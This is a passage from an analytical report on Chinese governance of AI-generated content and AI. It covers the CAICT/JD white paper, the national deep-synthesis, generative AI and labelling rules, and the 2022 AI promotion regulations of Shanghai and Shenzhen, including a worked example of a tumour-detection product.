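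CAICT and JD gave more attention to large models that combine language and images. These models represent text and pictures in a shared mathematical space, where a description lies close to a matching image. CAICT and JD used DALL-E 2 as an example. The model produced a realistic dog when prompted to add a corgi to a sofa, but a painted dog in the style of the picture when prompted to add one inside a picture frame on the wall.

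The uses of AI-generated content were mostly commercial. News organisations generated earthquake reports within seconds or minutes, and shops used virtual presenters to sell goods overnight. One television producer replaced a lead actor's face after a scandal over the actor's academic record. CAICT and JD also described uses in teaching, customer service, medicine and engineering. Some of their evidence reads like marketing. They reported that 70 per cent of 3D shopping visits led to a purchase, several times the industry average, but gave no source or method. They also praised JD's own language model for leading a public benchmark.

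According to the paper, AI models were hard to explain, sensitive to small disturbances and liable to repeat biases in their training data. Text generators often filled in templates, and synthetic voices sounded mechanical. Many companies relied on outsourced moderators of uneven quality, and small firms released products before they could manage the risks. Cheap face-swapping and voice-changing tools made convincing fakes easy to produce, and the people who made them were hard to trace.

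Copyright in AI-generated content was also unsettled. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court took the view that only a human could be an author. A Shenzhen court then protected a financial article written by Tencent's software, in a ruling that CAICT and JD date to 2020. The two organizations also worried that mass imitation by AI could harm existing rights holders.

CAICT and JD wanted the government to subsidise the technology, clarify who was responsible for harmful content and settle the copyright question. They suggested that lawmakers require producers to disclose and label generated content, and platforms to get better at detecting fakes. They also wanted companies to label content voluntarily and publish reports on their moderation. They said industry bodies could draw up standards and blacklists, and the public would need to be taught to spot false information.

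### ChatGPT and the national rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It passed 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to the Chinese consultancy iResearch (2023). CAICT and JD had expected large language models to matter and had listed dialogue among their uses, but they did not foresee that a general-purpose chatbot would become the main product. Most of their examples were specialised tools for making media, and they did not discuss using the models to write software, which became one of the technology's most important uses.

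They also treated false information mainly as something that people make with AI. ChatGPT soon made people familiar with another kind, the false answers that a chatbot confidently gives to sincere questions. They called multimodal models an important step towards artificial general intelligence but did not consider whether people could keep control of such a system.

Their longer-term forecast that AI would move from assisting people to producing finished work on its own has held up well. They also repeated a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that generative AI would discover more than 30 per cent of drugs and materials by 2025, which was almost certainly far too high for drugs. Much of the rest assumed that demand would come from the metaverse, but chatbots spread without it, on ordinary phones and computers.

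On regulation, CAICT and JD were following China's internet regulator at least as much as anticipating it. Their white paper cited a draft of the regulator's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, that was published in January 2022 and already contained labelling requirements. The regulator and two ministries issued the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. The rules took effect in January 2023 and require providers to verify users' identities, add technical marks to generated content and attach visible labels where the public might be misled, including to text from chatbots that imitate people.

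The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, went further in regulating how companies build models. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and take steps to make answers more accurate. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model of the time could meet.

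The labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 come closest to what CAICT and JD recommended. Providers must add visible labels to generated content and hidden ones to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users when content is, or may be, synthetic. The industry ministry, which oversees CAICT, helped issue all three sets of rules, so the institute's researchers may well have contributed. There is no public evidence that the white paper influenced the rules.

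Courts continued to decide copyright questions about AI-generated content. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected an image a user had made with the generator Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected personal creative judgement. The ruling kept the court's 2019 requirement that a work have a human author.

The deep-synthesis rules also cover digital people and virtual scenes, so they apply to part of the metaverse. But they mainly govern how people make and distribute synthetic content, so they would do little to help the woman in VRChat, who complained about another player's conduct.

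## The Shanghai regulation on the AI industry

On 22 September 2022, nineteen days after the conference closed, Shanghai's legislature adopted a law to promote the AI industry. Most of its 72 articles require city departments to help AI companies get computing power, data, money and customers, and seven deal with governance and security. The official English version is the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022).

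### Drafting and the link to the conference

City officials had planned the law for months. In December 2021 the city's industry department issued a five-year AI plan to make Shanghai an internationally influential AI "highland", an aim that Article 4 of the regulation repeats. On 16 February 2022 the city government included an AI law among the 33 items in its legislative plan for the year, as China Banking News (2022) reported.

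The draft came out during the conference. MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022) reported it on 2 September and gave 13 September as the deadline for comments. Shanghai's legislators usually discuss a bill at one session and vote on it at a later one, so they had probably given this one a first reading over the summer. The draft already provided for an AI ethics committee and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision while officials relax some rules.

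On 8 September officials met companies at an AI business park in Yangpu District to discuss the draft. According to Xinmin, company representatives wanted faster patent review for every technology that serves the AI industry, not only for AI itself. They also asked for a clause supporting private companies, so that business parks could offer them subsidies and tax rebates. Article 35 of the final text covers "relevant AI patent applications", which may be a small concession to the first request, but no clause is specifically for private companies. Legislators voted nine days after the comment period ended, and the regulation took effect on 1 October, nine days after the vote.

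The only mention of WAIC is in Article 11, which names it, together with the China International Import Expo, as a platform for international cooperation. Press coverage does not describe any official presenting the draft at the conference, and Xinmin noted only that the consultation opened during the event. *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang, 2022) covers both the regulation and the conference but does not connect them.

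The overlap in September looks largely accidental, because when the city scheduled the law in February, the organisers still expected to hold the conference in July. The two are more closely connected through the industry department, which helped run the conference and which Article 6 puts in charge of the AI sector. The regulation does not mention the metaverse, though Article 71 counts virtual and augmented reality among AI technologies.

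### What the city offers companies

Article 2 defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive the environment, acquire knowledge and use it "to obtain the best outcomes". The AI industry includes chips, software and devices, as well as other industries that use AI. Article 71 adds examples from a national plan, such as machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. This broad definition does little harm in a law that mostly provides support, but it also makes the governance chapter apply to almost any modern software.

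Under Article 13, the industry department must write procedures for supplying public computing power and ensure that small and medium-sized companies have access to it. Officials may also grant computing power as a reward. Article 40 directs them to promote Chinese-designed AI chips in large projects such as public computing centres. The draft gave priority to AI chips before news broke of the American restrictions on Nvidia and AMD, so the policy was probably not a response to those restrictions.

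The city must publish and update a list of public data that companies can use, and open health and self-driving data in stages according to their type and sensitivity (Article 18). It encourages companies to sell data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange. Business associations are to draw up a catalogue of recommended algorithm models. *Shanghai Rolls out Regulations to Boost AI Development* (Zhong, 2022) describes the catalogue as a way to make trading in such models less risky and more efficient.

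Article 31 directs special support to "firsts", such as the first production run of an AI chip or the first version of a software product. Districts may add their own money to a city grant. Article 33 provides for a government AI fund aimed at early projects and fast-growing start-ups. Neither article gives an amount. Article 47 lets public bodies, with approval, buy innovative products without an open tender, which may be worth more to a young company than a grant.

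A strategic advisory committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies advises the city government on major decisions (Article 7). Government departments and state-owned companies must take the lead in buying "safe and reliable" AI from a list of demonstration uses (Article 46). Articles 59 to 63 cover the city's own use of AI in traffic management, public security, emergency response and the management of glass façades. The city also wants AI to help courts sort cases, collect evidence and read legal documents.

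### The governance chapter

The English translation makes the regulation sound stricter than it is. Its most common phrase is "This Municipality shall", as in "shall encourage", but the Chinese text often just reads "the city encourages". The Chinese word for a legal duty, *yingdang*, appears less often, and many of the duties fall on officials. The table sorts the main governance provisions by their effect.

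| Article | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Testing algorithm models and explaining them to the public | Encourages companies |
| 64 | Security inspections of AI applications | Instructs officials |
| 65 | Risk tiers and sandbox trials | Instructs officials to "explore" them |
| 65 | Compliance review of high-risk products | Binds companies in principle, but depends on later procedures |
| 65 | Disclosure and later control for medium- and low-risk products | Binds companies in principle, but depends on later procedures |
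| 65 | Leniency for minor breaches | Permits officials to act |
| 66 | Expert committee on AI ethics | Instructs the city to create it |
| 67 | Banned products and conduct | Binds companies |
| 68 | Safeguards for biometric identification | Binds companies |
| 69 | AI in hiring and managing staff | Binds employers |
| 70 | Alternatives for people who cannot easily use an AI public service | Binds service providers |

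Article 65 sets out the main controls. The city keeps a list of high-risk products and reviews whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. For all other products it relies on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards, so that companies can start trials sooner. The article leaves the procedures for both groups to the city government and sets no deadline for writing them.

The ethics committee organises the drafting of guidelines, advises officials and companies, and assesses risks in areas such as health and public safety. It cannot approve a product, stop its sale or fine its maker.

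Article 67, the most firmly worded provision, bars companies from offering products that endanger public security or users' safety, violate privacy, or discriminate by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religion. It also bans price discrimination by algorithm, monopoly conduct and unlawful uses of synthetic media. But the regulation has no penalty clause, so officials can punish a company only if it also breaks another law. Most of the listed conduct was already illegal under national laws on personal information, consumer protection and competition.

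### A hospital diagnosis system

While a Shanghai start-up is developing software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, for example, the regulation mainly helps it. The company can seek public computing power and apply for health data, and may be able to deduct extra research costs from its taxes under national rules. Under Article 45, the city must also support work on diagnostic algorithms and guide companies through registering medical devices.

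The company must still register the software under national medical-device law before selling it for diagnosis. Shanghai cannot waive that requirement, so the city offers advice and support for entering a faster national procedure for innovative devices. The national review is likely to be the most demanding check the product faces.

The company would next want to know its risk tier. Article 65 does not define "high risk", and a product is subject to the high-risk rules only if the city lists it. This product seems high-risk, because a missed tumour can kill a patient and Article 66 includes health among the areas where the ethics committee should assess risks. If the city lists the product, the company needs a compliance review, but Article 65 does not specify who carries it out, whether it must come before the first sale, or what evidence is enough. If the city does not list it, the company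 must make a disclosure in advance, but the article does not specify what it must disclose or to whom.

Article 16 encourages the company to have the software evaluated, for example by testing how it copes with altered or poor-quality scans. If the model involves "public interests", the article also encourages the company to send the report to the industry department and explain in plain language how the model works, but none of these steps is required.

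If the software misses more tumours in women than in men, Article 67 could apply, because it bans products that discriminate against a "user" on the basis of sex. However, the user could be the patient, the doctor or the hospital. The regulation also sets no threshold for how large a difference in error rates counts as discrimination, and has no rule on whether the company must have known about the difference. A patient harmed by a missed tumour would have to rely on national law, because the regulation does not divide liability between the company and the hospital. Article 36 only encourages insurers to develop suitable policies and supports users in buying them.

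If the company's breach is on the city's list of minor offences, officials may respond with criticism and guidance instead of a penalty. Article 65 does not define "minor". Late paperwork would be an easy case. An unreported software update that slightly changes the error rate would be harder to judge, since its effect on patients may take years to appear.

If the hospital makes the software part of a public service, Article 70 fairly clearly requires it to consider the needs of older and disabled people, among others, and to provide alternatives where necessary. For example, an older patient who cannot use an app to collect a scan result should have another way to get it.

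### Shenzhen's regulation

Shenzhen, a technology centre in Guangdong province, passed its own AI law on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. The city took longer than Shanghai to pass its law. Its legislature had published a draft on 14 July 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) called Shenzhen's law China's first special legislation on the AI industry, which is correct by date of adoption. Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) called Shanghai's law the first at provincial level, which is also correct because Shanghai has the rank of a province and Shenzhen does not. Shanghai's law took effect a month before Shenzhen's.

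The two laws share most of their structure. Shenzhen also supports computing, data and funding, has an ethics committee, and sets different rules for high-risk products and all others. It too leaves the details of the risk tiers to a later document. But Shenzhen's regulation puts several duties on companies that Shanghai's does not:

- A company must review the ethics of its products and assess their risks to public safety and individual rights, among other things (Article 72).
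- It must include ethics in its professional rules and staff training (Article 69).
- It must explain its algorithms in a way the public can understand if they are used in public decisions or in businesses that affect the public interest (Article 71). Shanghai only encourages this.

Shenzhen's ethics committee can also evaluate and supervise how companies follow ethical rules, but the city's industry department handles its daily work, which makes the committee less independent of the officials who promote AI. Article 70 encourages the public to report violations. Article 72 adds no new fine, but it refers officials and companies to the penalties that offenders face under the Civil Code and other laws.

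The maker of the chest-scan software would therefore have more to do in Shenzhen. Article 44, the city's best-known concession, allows trials of low-risk products that meet advanced international standards but have no Chinese standard yet. The maker would probably not benefit from it, because it excludes fields that involve personal safety. Article 46 would help more, because it encourages hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews for clinical trials.

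Shenzhen's legislators removed a list of AI risks from their 2021 draft. According to DataGuidance (2021), the list included the risk that a system's behaviour goes beyond the range its makers planned, understood and could control, which comes close to loss of control. The final law keeps "secure and controllable" as a principle but does not describe such a risk, and neither does Shanghai's law.

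The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated both the Shanghai and Shenzhen laws. Its introduction to *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) mentioned ethical guidelines against discrimination and invasion of privacy, while it summarised the Shanghai law as an effort to gather computing power, data centres, finance and talent and to use AI in running the city. The laws do differ in emphasis, but Shanghai's also bans discrimination and privacy violations.

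### The case for a promotion law

Yan Rui, the legislature's director of legal affairs, told reporters on the day of the vote that the law aimed to promote the industry and so emphasised innovation and "guidance for future development". Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, defended leniency for minor breaches, saying that research is a process of "constantly making mistakes" and that tolerating small errors in research and development is an international convention. *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (Wang, 2022) quotes both.

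Weng's argument works for a laboratory, where a failed experiment mostly wastes the researchers' time. But Article 65 covers minor offences committed "in the AI development", and its stated purpose is to make companies' production and business operations comply with the law. Once a company sells a product, its customers may suffer from a mistake. A better defence of the clause is that officials can apply it only "in accordance with the law", so they cannot excuse a breach that a national law requires them to punish.

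Shi Zhiru, a vice-president of the technology company Dgene, praised the law for stressing standards on algorithm performance, data security and privacy. Article 37 tells officials to support such standards but gives companies and their associations a leading role in writing them. That probably makes the standards more practical, and may make them easier for those companies to meet.

Xinmin Evening News gave the law almost the opposite emphasis. Its report on the day of the vote said AI development must keep to a "bottom line" of conduct and listed the banned acts, but did not mention computing power or funding. Neither newspaper quoted a critic of the law.

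The law can be criticised for containing few duties that a court or regulator could enforce. Its supporters could reply that national law already covered medical devices, personal data and consumer fraud, and that heavy city rules might drive companies to Shanghai's neighbours. They could also argue that nobody knew in 2022 which AI products would matter, so detailed rules would soon have been out of date. ChatGPT appeared two months after the law took effect, which supports that view. But these arguments justify leaving technical details to later documents better than they justify omitting penalties. China's law on administrative penalties allows a provincial-level legislature to set fines, so Shanghai's legislators could, for instance, have set one for failing to undergo a compliance review and left the list of products open.

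### What happened afterwards

The city later carried out much of what the support chapters describe. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported that in 2024 the city issued a new AI implementation plan and released a dataset of a million items for training robots. An AI business cluster in Xuhui had attracted nearly 100 start-ups working on large models. The city also published two sets of guidelines on humanoid robots and embodied AI, a subject related to Article 42, which calls for standards that grade robots by intelligence. The regulation may have helped, but the boom that followed ChatGPT would have pushed the city in this direction anyway.

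By the end of 2024, 60 of the city's large models had passed official filing. The filing system comes from the national rules on generative AI, so this figure is a poor measure of the regulation's own controls. It is unclear whether the city ever issued the high-risk list or the procedures that Article 65 calls for, and without them the compliance review is only a general principle.

In December 2024, the city government's website still carried the 2022 text unamended. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping visited Shanghai and urged the city to take the lead in AI development and governance, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026).

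Other cities continued to pass promotion laws, some of them narrower. Hangzhou adopted one for embodied AI robots in December 2025. *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (Hangzhou Municipal Government, 2025) described it as another national first. Nanjing's legislators gave a general AI promotion bill its first reading in the summer of 2026. China City News (2026) reported that the bill would support open-source communities and "one-person companies". An official in Nanjing complained that many new AI products still lacked a practical use, a problem that Shanghai had tried to solve in 2022 with its lists of demonstration uses.

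China still had no general AI law in late 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not send one to the national legislature. A group of scholars led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own version, which DigiChina, a Stanford University project, released in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Their draft included a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit. Article 9 of the Shanghai regulation only directs officials to explore a negative list.

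Legislators instead added AI to an existing law. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported in October that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law would add provisions on the "safe and sound development" of AI. The national legislature passed the amendment later that month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new AI article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. Like most of the Shanghai regulation, it instructs the government and puts no new duty directly on companies.
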